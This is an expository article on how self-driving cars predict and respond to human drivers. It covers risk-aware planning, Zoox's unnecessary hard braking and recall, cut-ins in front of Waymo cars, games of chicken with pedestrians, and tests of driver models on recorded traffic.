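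Kwon and colleagues tested whether better predictions improve a robot's behaviour, using a cup-stacking task rather than driving. Ten people built towers alongside a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the risk-aware model, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance because it got in their way less often. The researchers treat that distance as an indicator of safety, but it is a much less direct measure than a crash rate.

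### Risk preference in a merge

Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, applied a related idea to merging. They summarised each driver's attitude to risk in one number, θ, which here has a different meaning from the θ in the noisily rational model. It ran from −5 for strongly risk-seeking drivers to +5 for strongly risk-averse ones. The cost that a driver perceives in an uncertain manoeuvre is

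> felt cost = (1/θ) × log(average of exp(θ × cost))

Suppose a manoeuvre has a cost of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its average cost is 1. A driver with θ = 1 treats it as costing 1.43 and would prefer a certain cost of 1, while a driver with θ = −1 treats it as costing 0.57 and would prefer the manoeuvre to that certain cost.

The software watches a driver for 5 seconds and scores how aggressive they seem from behaviour such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. It converts that score to a value of θ with a linear formula, then solves a game to find paths for both the human and the self-driving car. In simulated merges, two risk-averse drivers kept further apart than two risk-seeking ones, and a risk-averse driver was more likely to yield to a risk-seeking one.

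Chandra and colleagues compared the extra model with a planner that assumes every driver is neutral about risk. The neutral planner may let the car get too close to an aggressive driver, or cause a short deadlock with a cautious one as each waits for the other to move. The largest error in the predicted minimum distance was 0.0425 m, or 10%. Four centimetres would hardly matter on a road, but a 10% error might if it held at larger distances.

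Chandra and colleagues say that modelling human drivers makes navigation safer, but they base this on the error in distance and do not report collisions. The human data came from people driving with a keyboard, and a separate simulator produced the merges. In a user study, 26 of 27 people could tell which of two video clips showed the aggressive driver. This shows that θ produces recognisable driving styles, but not that the software can predict what a particular driver will do.

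Both studies are several years old, and the main difficulties remain. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) reports that prospect-theory models produce cautious and aggressive driving styles without a separate reward for each. It also finds that their parameters are hard to estimate from driving data, and that the models describe single decisions but not how choices develop over time. This last limitation matters for the Las Vegas crash because the driver first moved forward and then stopped.

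Some newer merging methods apply caution to the self-driving car's own choices. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a planner that infers whether a human intends to yield and also considers the average of the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. The bet with a 1% chance of losing 300 and a 99% chance of gaining 5 is worth +1.95 on average. Its worst 5% of outcomes include the 1% that are crashes and another 4% that are successes, so their average is (0.01 × −300 + 0.04 × 5) / 0.05 = −56. A planner that requires this figure to stay above, say, −20 would reject the bet. It would still miss the danger if its driver model left out drivers who stop.

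*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) sets the planner's safety limit according to the user's risk preference and the density of traffic. This could make the ride more comfortable, but a user who accepts a riskier merge also accepts the extra risk for the people in the next lane.

### Braking for a collision that wasn't coming

A self-driving car can also be too cautious. On 13 March 2025, less than four weeks before the Las Vegas crash, Zoox filed a recall of 258 vehicles because their software could brake hard without good reason. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) reports that this could happen when a motorcyclist quickly approached from behind or when a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Claims Journal (2025) adds that the crosswalk problem arose when the Zoox car's light had just turned green.

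Two crashes in April 2024 had prompted the regulator's investigation. Both involved Toyota Highlanders that Zoox had fitted with its software, each with a safety driver. In the chronology it filed with NHTSA, Zoox wrote that the car in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it on 24 April. A motorcyclist accelerating behind the car, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of it. Four days later in San Francisco, a lane-splitting motorcyclist came up quickly behind another Zoox car and crossed from its left side to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the car. Both riders had minor injuries, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024).

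In the San Francisco crash, the response to a predicted collision helped cause a real one. Suppose, with invented numbers, a motorcycle is 10 m behind a car and closing at 5 m/s. If the car holds its speed, after one second the gap is 5 m and the time to collision is 1 second, so the rider can still move around the car. If the car instead brakes at 4 m/s², after one second the gap is 3 m and the closing speed is 9 m/s. The time to collision is then a third of a second, too short for the rider to react.

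NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) identified the same shift in risk. In both crashes, the car had braked for a road user who was not ahead of it, and the agency warned that the danger was "particularly acute to road users behind". It asked Zoox for data on every hard-braking event above 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), including the predicted paths of the road users that influenced the braking and the software's confidence in those predictions. The public accounts of the Google and Cruise collisions lacked such data.

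NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March 2025. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that Zoox's software contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries, but it publishes none of the confidence figures. Zoox had argued that neither problem was a defect, because the situations were rare and the severity was low, and said that neither had recurred since 28 April 2024. That record is hard to judge without knowing how many miles its cars had driven since then. Zoox had put temporary restrictions in place within a day of each crash.

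The braking recall shows why hard braking would have carried its own risk in Las Vegas. In the earlier calculation, braking carried 0.01 units of harm, so the planner should brake even if there is a 90% chance that the other driver will continue. With a motorcyclist close behind, the harm from braking might be 0.2. Steering, at 0.1, would then be less harmful, although gentler braking that starts earlier could be better than either. A planner that accounts only for the car in the driveway would make the same choice with or without the motorcyclist.

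Drivers have continued to hit Zoox cars from behind since the recall, though not necessarily because the cars were too cautious. Platform Aeronaut reproduces a June 2025 report in which an SUV hit an empty Zoox robotaxi that had braked almost to a stop at traffic cones. It also records an October 2025 crash in which a Zoox car was slowing for a left turn when an oncoming driver, also turning left, accelerated abruptly. The Zoox car braked, and the car behind hit it. A careful human might have braked too, and Zoox's narrative doesn't include how hard its car braked.

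## Drivers who cut in front of self-driving cars or try to stay ahead

Some drivers may push in front of a self-driving car or speed up so that it can't move in ahead of them, unlike the driver in Las Vegas who stopped to let a robotaxi pass. They could have at least three motives. Drivers who distrust the car may not want to be behind it because they expect it to brake for no reason. Others may be in a hurry and expect it to give way. Drivers who have noticed that it brakes promptly may also feel safe leaving it less room.

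The car should predict different responses to its merge signal depending on which of these motives a driver has. A distrustful driver may speed up even with nothing to gain. A driver looking for an advantage will speed up if getting ahead saves time. A driver who trusts the car to brake has no reason to resist the merge, but may at another time cut in front of the car more closely than its driver model predicts.

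A driver who cuts in close, trusting a self-driving car to brake, may be judging the risk correctly. Suppose one car cuts in front of another while both are doing 50 km/h (14 m/s), and both then brake equally hard until they stop. The gap shrinks by the distance the rear car travels before it starts braking. If a human driver takes 1 second to react, that distance is 14 m, so a gap of 9.5 m ends in a collision. If a self-driving car reacts in 0.5 seconds, it is 7 m, so a gap of 7.5 m is just enough. These reaction times are illustrative, but a shorter gap in front of a self-driving car isn't necessarily more dangerous than a longer one in front of a human driver.

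### A car that always gives way

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) describes what could happen once people learn that a car will always yield. It compares a street crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually wait for human drivers, who may be drunk or distracted, but they can step out in front of a self-driving car because they know it is neither. In the paper's model, according to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the pedestrian yields to a human-driven car but not to a self-driving one.

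*Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), a post on an economics blog, illustrates the game with these payoffs. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Car keeps going | Car gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | −5, −3 | 3, 1 |
| Pedestrian waits | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice alone: the car goes and the pedestrian waits, or the pedestrian crosses and the car gives way. If the car always gives way, the pedestrian should always cross.

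The same table shows how little uncertainty it takes to make people wait. If *q* is the chance that the car keeps going, crossing is worth −5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) and waiting is worth *q*, so waiting is better when *q* is above one third. If the pedestrian loses 500 points in a collision instead of 5, waiting is better when *q* is above about 0.6%. Human drivers who are occasionally inattentive can therefore unintentionally deter people from crossing.

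Millard-Ball suggests that self-driving cars might also cut in front of each other, because each could count on the other to brake. A human driver could reason the same way. His argument is based on incentives, not measurements, and he adds that the car must have enough distance to stop. The car in the earlier example needed 7 m, so a driver who cuts in 5 m ahead of a self-driving car at 50 km/h and then brakes hard may get hit.

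### Cut-ins in front of Waymo cars

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 scenes of 9.1 seconds each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of traffic recordings made by Waymo's cars in several US cities. They looked for human drivers who cut in front of the Waymo car or another human driver nearby, and measured the gap behind the car cutting in at the moment it crossed into the lane.

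| | In front of the Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap at matched speeds | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gap under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Gap from 5 m to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| Gap of 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

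Of the gaps in front of the Waymo car, 68.0% were under 10 m, compared with 51.8% of those in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues conclude that people accept less room in front of the Waymo car. They think some drivers may be exploiting the car and others may have learned to trust its braking.

The difference in medians is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the two groups overlap heavily. If one cut-in were picked at random from each group, the Waymo car would have the smaller gap about 57% of the time. Its gaps cluster between 5 m and 10 m, and the share under 5 m, where a sudden stop would be most dangerous, is smaller than in the other group. If many drivers had been pushing in as closely as they could, that share should have been larger in front of the Waymo car.

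A 7.5 m gap is much less dangerous if it is growing. In 91.4% of the Waymo cut-ins, the gap was not shrinking when the other car crossed into the lane. Alhuraish and colleagues write that drivers approached the Waymo car at "higher closing speeds", and elsewhere that the Waymo car was at least as fast as the car cutting in. Their own figures contradict this, because the median car cutting in was 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car and so was pulling away.

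At the median speeds, the gap in front of the Waymo car grows by 1.9 m every second, and the gap in front of a human driver by 1.1 m. The Waymo car's gap starts 2 m shorter, but the two would be equal after about 2.3 seconds, at roughly 12 m. This is a rough estimate, because medians don't describe any actual pair of cars and some drivers will have braked after moving over.

Most of the cut-ins seem to have been mild, judging by how little the cars behind slowed down. In the 2 seconds after a cut-in, the Waymo car typically slowed by 2.4 km/h and human drivers by 1.4 km/h, equivalent to average braking of 0.34 and 0.20 m/s². In the 61 Waymo cut-ins with a shrinking gap, the median time to collision was 10.2 seconds. It was 8.3 seconds for cut-ins in front of human drivers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

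Alhuraish and colleagues also replay one cut-in that they call representative. The driver entered the lane 7.6 m ahead of the Waymo car, already moving 3 m/s slower than it, and kept braking. The gap fell to 5 m and the time to collision to 1.1 seconds before the Waymo car slowed enough to recover. A cut-in like this can endanger the people in both cars, but fewer than one in ten of the Waymo cut-ins began with a shrinking gap.

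### Problems with the measurements

Some of the reported figures cannot be right as defined. Alhuraish and colleagues define the minimum distance as the smallest bumper-to-bumper distance during the lane change, so it can't exceed the gap at one moment of that lane change. Yet its medians, 12.10 m for the Waymo car and 13.21 m for human drivers, are larger than that gap. They may have measured the minimum distance between the centres of the cars, which would add roughly a car's length, but this is a guess.

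The lane changes also seem too quick. The median time from crossing the line to settling in the new lane was 0.6 seconds, barely above the 0.5 seconds that the search required. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) sorted lane changes from the same dataset into two groups, which lasted 3.6 and 4.6 seconds on average. They started timing earlier in the manoeuvre, but the difference is large enough that some of the 706 events may have been brief drifts or tracking errors.

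Even if the gap measurements are accurate, the shorter gaps may result from how the Waymo car drives rather than from drivers' attitudes to self-driving cars. The Waymo car leaves more room ahead of it than most people do, and Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge that this may produce the shorter gaps. A driver who overtakes it and finds a long empty space can move over early, because the gap behind will keep growing. There is often less space to move into between two human-driven cars, which could explain why more of those gaps were under 5 m.

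Matching the speeds only partly solves the problem. The matched comparison covers 291 Waymo cut-ins and 1,007 others in which the car behind was traveling at 40 to 65 km/h, and speeds could still differ within that range. The human baseline is also uncertain. Alhuraish and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 3,000 lane changes with a median gap of about 8 m, which is about 1.6 m below their own figure for human drivers and only about 0.4 m above their figure for the Waymo car.

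The comparison also includes only gaps that drivers accepted, so it can't show whether they were bolder beside the Waymo car. They were not bolder if they turned down as many 7 m gaps there as they would beside anyone else. The difference between 706 and 3,172 can't show this either, because each scene contains one Waymo car and may contain many human drivers.

### Did people drive more aggressively around the Waymo car?

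Chung and colleagues examined 7,636 lane changes in the same dataset, and their counts allow a more direct test of the motives. They used a clustering algorithm to divide the drivers changing lanes into an aggressive group, who changed lanes more quickly and sharply, and a cooperative group. They divided the drivers behind in the same way, classing those who braked more and lost speed as cooperative. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

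| Lane change | Number | Aggressive lane change | Driver behind gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in front of human | 5,397 | 43.1% | 25.5% |
| Human in front of Waymo car | 1,706 | 38.6% | 33.1% |
| Waymo car in front of human | 533 | 31.0% | 32.5% |

The Waymo car yielded more often than human drivers did, as Millard-Ball's argument assumes. But people changed lanes aggressively in front of it slightly less often than they did in front of other human drivers.

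The last row is the best available evidence on drivers who want to stay ahead. When the Waymo car moved in front of people, 32.5% of them gave way, compared with 25.5% when the other car had a human driver. If many people distrusted the Waymo car enough to race to stay ahead of it, fewer should have given way to it than to a human driver. Both differences are too large to be explained by chance if the events were independent.

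These counts don't rule out distrust, though. A driver who accelerates early enough to stay ahead prevents the lane change, so the encounter never enters the data. The Waymo car may also have chosen easier moments to merge. The classification also can't distinguish a driver slowing for a red light from one making room. Chung and colleagues warn that the dataset contains inaccuracies, and they present their paper as a method rather than an evaluation of Waymo.

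The researchers also estimated which payoffs would best explain each driver's choices in the recordings, and used them to identify the kind of game the driver was playing. Among people changing lanes in front of the Waymo car, the payoffs matched the game of chicken in only 2 of 1,706 cases. Most cases weren't a social dilemma of any kind. The model predicts individual outcomes only moderately well, so the exact count deserves little weight, but the results give no sign that people commonly played chicken with the Waymo car.

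The shorter gaps and gentler lane changes are compatible, because a driver who passes the Waymo car, moves over smoothly and pulls away would produce both. This behavior fits a driver who trusts the Waymo car to brake, or who has plenty of road ahead, better than one trying to force it to yield.

### What people expect of the car

Experiments can change what drivers believe about a car while keeping its behaviour the same. Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, put 30 people in a driving simulator, behind a slow car on a two-lane rural road, where they had to decide whether to overtake before an oncoming car reached them. In one session, they knew the oncoming car was self-driving. In the other, they believed the experimenter was driving it from a second simulator, which was not connected to anything.

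Across 3,438 decisions, Mohammad and colleagues found no evidence that the type of car affected how willing people were to overtake (p = 0.29), although individuals differed a lot. They estimated that the odds of overtaking in front of the self-driving car were between about 30% lower and 12% higher than in front of the supposedly human-driven car, so a large increase in boldness across the group is unlikely.

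However, drivers are unlikely to exploit self-driving cars when overtaking on a rural road. The two cars approached each other at about 85 to 170 km/h, so even excellent brakes on the oncoming car would not make a misjudged overtake safe. A driver who cuts in ahead of a car travelling in the same direction can rely much more on that car's brakes.

Earlier experiments on other manoeuvres disagree about whether people accept shorter gaps in front of self-driving cars. Mohammad and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because some participants were told in advance how such cars behave. Teams led by Soni and by Trende gave participants this information and found that they accepted shorter gaps. At least three studies that didn't give it found no difference.

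If the briefings explain the disagreement, people respond to their beliefs about self-driving cars rather than to the cars themselves. People pick up these beliefs from the news, friends and their own encounters, so a driver model could become outdated even if the car doesn't change.

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) showed how quickly people can learn from such encounters. Participants played 20 rounds of an online game in which two cars arrived at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. The car that started nearer the bridge had the right of way. Each round paid 13 cents, minus a cent for every 2 seconds the participant took to cross.

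In the control group, 18 people faced a self-driving car that backed off the bridge whenever they drove onto it. Cooper and colleagues defined bullying as forcing the car back when it had the right of way, or blocking it until time ran out. Sixteen of the 18 bullied the car, all of them more than once. Only 32% of the group described their own driving as fair.

This experiment is the clearest demonstration that people will exploit a car that always yields, but the game made that easy. Participants earned money by going first and couldn't get hurt, so they didn't face the large loss that makes people hesitate in Millard-Ball's version. The experiment shows that people can learn the car's weakness in a few minutes, but it didn't measure how many would exploit it in traffic.

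### If many drivers did it

*Modeling Autonomous Vehicle-Targeted Aggressive Merging Behaviors in Mixed Traffic Environment* (Bae, Hunter and colleagues, 2023) simulates a motorway exit where some human drivers target self-driving cars. These drivers stay in the faster lane instead of joining the queue for the exit, and look for the self-driving car furthest ahead that they can reach. They move in front of it as soon as their rear bumper has passed its front bumper. They behave normally towards other human drivers.

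The simulated self-driving car doesn't anticipate any of this. It starts to slow only when the other car enters its lane, as a car would if its model of other drivers never predicted an aggressive merge.

Bae and colleagues tested 50 combinations of traffic density, share of self-driving cars and share of aggressive drivers, running each ten times. In light traffic, pushing in saved no significant time. In heavy traffic with a queue, aggressive drivers got through faster, but the average time for everyone hardly changed, so their gain came at other people's expense. Self-driving cars lost the most time. Human drivers who weren't aggressive also lost time, because some were queuing behind a car that others kept cutting in front of. Sometimes several drivers cut in front of the same car, bringing it and everyone behind it to a complete stop.

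Bae and colleagues assumed the aggressive behaviour rather than observing it, and deliberately made it extreme. They did not measure safety, but they note that a human driver may not stop in time if a self-driving car ahead brakes in an emergency. The simulation shows how much others could lose if drivers behaved like this, and suggests the effect would be greatest in queues, where drivers have the most to gain.

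### How a model trained on human traffic goes wrong

A model trained on how human drivers treat each other will mispredict them when they treat a self-driving car differently. These errors can affect the car when someone cuts in front of it and when it tries to merge.

Suppose a self-driving car is following a lorry at 50 km/h with a gap of 20 m. Its prediction model has learned that drivers who cut in leave about 9.5 m behind them and 7 m in front. A car 5 m long would then need a gap of 21.5 m, so the model predicts that nobody will move in. But a driver who is happy with 7.5 m in front and behind needs only 20 m and could cut in.

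The car can still respond once the other driver starts to move over, but at 50 km/h the missing 2 m leaves it 0.14 seconds less to react. With a correct forecast, it could have gained those 2 m by slowing at a barely noticeable 1 m/s² for 2 seconds before the other car crossed the line. Without one, it may have to brake harder, which also puts the vehicle behind at risk.

When a self-driving car is merging, the dangerous error is to overestimate how often human drivers will make room. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 drivers make room for another human driver but only 60 do so for a self-driving car. A planner based on the first figure would predict 20 refusals when there are actually 40. In each of the additional 20, the car has to abandon the merge or continue into a closing gap, as the simulated car did with Berkeley's aggressive driver. Chung and colleagues' counts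 suggest the opposite for Waymo, so this problem is possible but researchers have not measured it.

A company can reduce both errors by training the model on recordings of how people drive around its self-driving cars. But those recordings show how people responded to the way the cars drove at the time. If the company makes its cars yield less, drivers may stop cutting in so closely, or they may keep trying until they learn that the cars have changed. Either way, the old recordings are a poor guide to how people will drive during the transition.

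Longer-term predictions conflict. Millard-Ball's argument implies that exploitation will spread as self-driving cars become common. Chung and colleagues simulated human drivers and self-driving cars meeting repeatedly in the lane changes they had recorded. Each group copied its more successful members, and cooperation increased whatever the share of self-driving cars. That result depends on payoffs estimated from past behaviour and on the assumption that drivers learn by imitation, so it can't settle whether exploitation will spread.

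### Leaving more room

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that self-driving cars add at least 2 m to the distance they keep when another car could move in from the next lane. They argue that a car set to slow down when a gap falls to 9.57 m may not react at 7.58 m. This argument makes little sense for a simple threshold, because 7.58 m is already below it. It could apply to a neural network that has learned to treat such gaps as normal, but then retraining the network would be a better fix than adding distance.

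A larger gap gives the self-driving car longer to react, but it also makes cutting in more attractive to other drivers. At motorway speeds, each cut-in delays the passengers only slightly. In the example with the lorry, a car that cuts in leaves a gap of 7.5 m, so the self-driving car must drop back 12.5 m to restore its 20 m gap and loses about 0.9 seconds. With a 22 m gap, it loses about 1 second, so ten cut-ins would delay a passenger by about 10 seconds.

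Cutting in front of a self-driving car causes a longer delay in a queue, where the car may have to stop and hold up everyone behind it. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes one of Millard-Ball's scenarios, in which people keep driving themselves because a car that gives way to everybody is too slow. His other scenarios include rules and barriers to restrain people who take advantage of such cars.

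### Hiding which cars drive themselves

Drivers have to recognise a self-driving car to single it out. Chung and colleagues cite a field experiment in which drivers following a self-driving car behaved differently only when they could see that it was self-driving. Bae and colleagues, whose simulated drivers always know which cars to target, ask whether self-driving cars should look distinctive.

*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles (2018)* models a related problem, in which a cyclist must decide whether to cross knowing only the probability that the approaching car is self-driving. The decision therefore depends on how common self-driving cars are.

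Suppose human drivers keep going 60% of the time and self-driving cars never do. If a share *p* of all cars drive themselves, the chance that an unmarked car keeps going is 0.6 × (1 − *p*). Under the crossing game's payoffs, crossing is the better choice when this chance is below one third, which happens once more than 44% of cars are self-driving. Below that share, looking like human-driven cars protects unmarked self-driving cars.

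Above that level, it becomes dangerous to hide which cars are self-driving. People would step into the road or cut in, assuming the approaching car will probably yield, and some of those cars would have human drivers who don't. If self-driving cars were marked, people could at least tell which cars to be careful with.

Disguising self-driving cars also has a drawback while they are rare, because a motorcyclist who doesn't recognise a Zoox car won't know to leave extra room in case it brakes unexpectedly. Other road users may still recognise a disguised car by its sensors. In Mohammad and colleagues' simulator, the car that was supposed to have a human driver differed from the self-driving one by having a visible person at the wheel and no laser scanner.

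### Driving more assertively

A self-driving car could also discourage people from pushing in if it didn't always yield. Soni and Fox (2026; not the Soni whose team studied accepted gaps) tested a version of this with a real vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. Their software treats an encounter as a series of small games of chicken. At each step, it calculates a probability of slowing down, which rises as the vehicle and the pedestrian get closer but never reaches 100%. The vehicle might therefore keep going, which gives the pedestrian a reason to wait.

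Twenty-seven people each crossed the vehicle's path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, and participants had to take very small steps to move slowly too. The pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. People became more likely to slow down as they approached the vehicle, much as the model predicts.

We can't infer much from the result about whether people feared a collision. The model fitted their behaviour best when it treated a collision as being as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas the software had assumed 100 seconds. Soni and Fox think people may have been avoiding uncomfortable closeness rather than injury. They didn't compare the vehicle with one that always yields, so we can't tell from the experiment whether its assertiveness made anyone more cautious.

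A person on board could stop the vehicle at any time and had to do so three times. The participants involved said they had been testing this person on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. They took more risks because they knew somebody would stop the vehicle, which supports Millard-Ball's basic point.

For the threat to work, the car must sometimes carry it out, which is its main drawback. In the crossing game with a collision worth −500 points, the car must keep going about 0.6% of the time. Out of every 1,000 people who pushed in anyway, it would hit about 6 whom it could have avoided. A much smaller probability would cause fewer collisions, but people might never notice it and so have no reason to wait.

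Cooper and colleagues looked for a penalty that doesn't involve a collision. In the other group of their bridge experiment, the car still backed off when somebody bullied it, but it punished them in the next round. The policy, which they call a Stackelberg punishment, earns the car the most it can while capping the human's reward, however well the human responds. With the cap at 2 cents, the car drove onto the bridge and blocked it for 18 seconds before crossing.

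In the simplified game Cooper and colleagues used to calculate the policy, a person earned about 12 cents for going first and about 10 for waiting for the car. Bullying the car therefore gained them about 2 cents but cost them at least 8 in the next round. Of the 31 people in this group who bullied the car once, 17 did it again, compared with all 16 who bullied it once in the control group (p = 0.0016). The horn may account for some of the effect, because the car also sounded it when bullied and throughout the punishment. The researchers found informally that people didn't understand the car's behaviour without the horn.

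Punishing drivers who cut in is harder on a motorway, because they are usually gone before the self-driving car could retaliate and may never meet it again. Cars in a fleet could share number plates and treat known offenders differently, but their passengers and anyone stuck behind would have to sit through each punishment too.

Alhuraish and colleagues raise the milder possibility of making self-driving cars slightly less predictable while keeping their ability to avoid a collision. A car could sometimes wait a little longer before slowing for a driver who is edging towards its lane. The driver would then be less sure of getting in, but each delay would leave the car less distance to brake if the driver came in anyway. A vehicle moving at 0.2 m/s can come uncomfortably close to someone and still stop almost at once, but a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m in the half second before its brakes begin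 to work.

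## Checking the driver model before and during the manoeuvre

A self-driving car that holds its speed while another driver edges towards its lane depends heavily on its forecast of what that driver will do. Engineers can check the driver model in advance by comparing its predictions with recorded traffic. The car can also check the model on the road by comparing each forecast with what the driver then does. Some planners also move the car slightly to provoke a response from the driver.

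### Replaying 5,581 lane changes

Researchers have usually tested planners that rely on other drivers' responses against simulated humans, or against people viewing the road from above on a screen. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) argued that neither test shows whether the driver model works in traffic. Many of the simulated humans came from models that nobody had compared with natural driving, and people at a screen feel no motion and face no danger. Because trying an unproven planner on the road could hurt someone, they proposed testing the driver model by itself, preferably on recordings of people who did not know they were being filmed.

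For their own test, Siebinga and colleagues rebuilt the theory-of-mind model from the Berkeley planner of Sadigh and colleagues. Its reward has four terms: holding a preferred speed, keeping to the lane centre, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. They extracted 5,581 single lane changes to the left from highD, a collection of drone footage of German motorways. They left out moves to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the reward has no term for that rule.

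For each lane change, the researchers searched for the weights that best explained that driver's behaviour. They then ran a simulated driver with those weights from the same starting position. This was a best case for the model, because the weights had been fitted to the same situation and the simulation gave the driver the exact future paths of the surrounding vehicles.

The search for weights failed for 2,302 of the lane changes. In 97% of these failures, it seemed to be moving towards weights that reward a driver for departing from their preferred speed. The researchers had used each driver's highest recorded speed as that preferred speed, which may not suit real traffic. The other 3,279 simulated drivers behaved as follows.

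| What the simulated driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The model reproduced only 24% of the lane changes if the failed searches are included. Even the simulated drivers who changed lanes came closer to the vehicle ahead than the humans had, with a lower time to collision. Those who stayed in their lane mostly tailgated.

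A planner that used these forecasts would often brake or swerve for events that were not going to happen.

An average error in metres can hide a predicted collision. A predicted path that runs into a lorry may be only 1.5 m to the side of the path the human took. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) measures the error of a similar kind of model in metres, and reports that the model became less accurate when its reward ignored interactions with other vehicles, with an error of 2.2 m on test data. This supports including interactions, but the 2.2 m figure doesn't show whether the predicted car hit anything.

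The Delft test was harsh in that its simulated drivers planned only five video frames, or 0.2 seconds, ahead. In that time, a car at the average speed of 29.7 m/s covers 6 m, and the researchers' limit on sideways acceleration allowed a driver to shift the car's path by only about 3 cm. A longer planning horizon might have prevented some of the crashes.

The 26.7% figure is strong evidence that this model, fitted in this way, did not describe ordinary motorway drivers. It is not a crash rate for self-driving cars, because Siebinga and colleagues did not connect the model to a planner. The test also covered people who were changing lanes, whereas a merging car mainly needs to predict the driver behind the gap.

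### Drivers who act only when the risk feels too high

The Delft group later built a driver model that does not assume people maximise a reward. Siebinga (2024), in the dissertation *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, explains that many existing models describe one driver responding to others who do not respond in turn. In a real merge, both drivers adjust, and each infers the other's intentions from their speed and position. Siebinga also reports that people in similar situations choose different manoeuvres and carry them out differently, so a single forecast cannot fit them all.

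Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour*, give each simulated driver a plan and a set of probabilities for where the other car will be. The driver infers these probabilities from the other car's position, speed and acceleration. The perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will end up in the same place. The driver keeps to the plan until this risk exceeds a personal threshold, then changes the plan to bring the risk back down. If the risk then stays below a second, lower threshold for long enough, the driver returns to normal driving.

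A driver who does nothing may still be about to yield. In a made-up example, a driver acts only when the perceived risk passes 0.3, and the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.35 over three seconds. The driver holds a steady speed for two seconds and brakes in the third. A model that assumes drivers continually optimise would usually predict an earlier adjustment, so a planner using it might mistake the two seconds of steady speed for a refusal to yield.

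To test their model, Siebinga and colleagues used a simulator experiment with nine pairs of people. Each person saw the road from above and controlled only the speed of one of two cars, whose roads joined into one. The researchers told them to keep their initial speed but avoid a collision. Every pair drove 11 starting situations ten times each. In all 11, the cars would have collided if neither person had reacted. The researchers fitted the model's thresholds to each of the 18 drivers and simulated the same 990 merges.

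People collided in 28 merges and the simulated drivers in 29. The model also reproduced the large differences between individuals and the way people held one acceleration for a while and then switched to another. It was slightly too forceful, since its largest departures from the initial speed were on average 0.31 m/s greater than people's. The size of the initial speed difference had opposite effects on the simulated and real drivers.

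Some of the model's mistakes resembled human misunderstandings. In two runs, a simulated driver accelerated, then switched strategy and braked. By then the other driver had also begun to brake, and the first car had to stop completely. People also switched strategy halfway through a merge, but none of them stopped completely.

The comparison shows that the model can reproduce the behaviour of the drivers it was fitted to, but not that it can predict other drivers. People also crashed about once in every 35 merges, far more often than they would on a road, so the experiment can't validate how the model represents danger. Siebinga considers the simplified merge, with only two drivers and no steering, the most important limitation. The same experiment is encouraging for prediction, though, because who merged first depended mostly on the cars' initial positions and speeds, which sensors can measure,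 and less on who was driving.

### Edging over to see what the driver does

A model that describes most drivers well can still be wrong about the one in the next lane. In *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) simulated motorway lane changes to compare a planner that knew every driver's hidden traits with one that assumed all drivers were alike. The planner that knew the traits did significantly better. The difference is the most that any method of inferring those traits could gain in that simulation.

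A self-driving car may learn little about a driver by watching from a distance. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, note that cautious and aggressive drivers both hold their speed if the self-driving car stays in its own lane. Their intentions show only when the car starts to move over. The Berkeley researchers had already used this effect in their 2016 planners, which edge towards a lane to test a driver's attention, a technique called probing.

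The software interprets the response with Bayes' rule, as Fu and colleagues' filter does to infer a driver's viewing angle.

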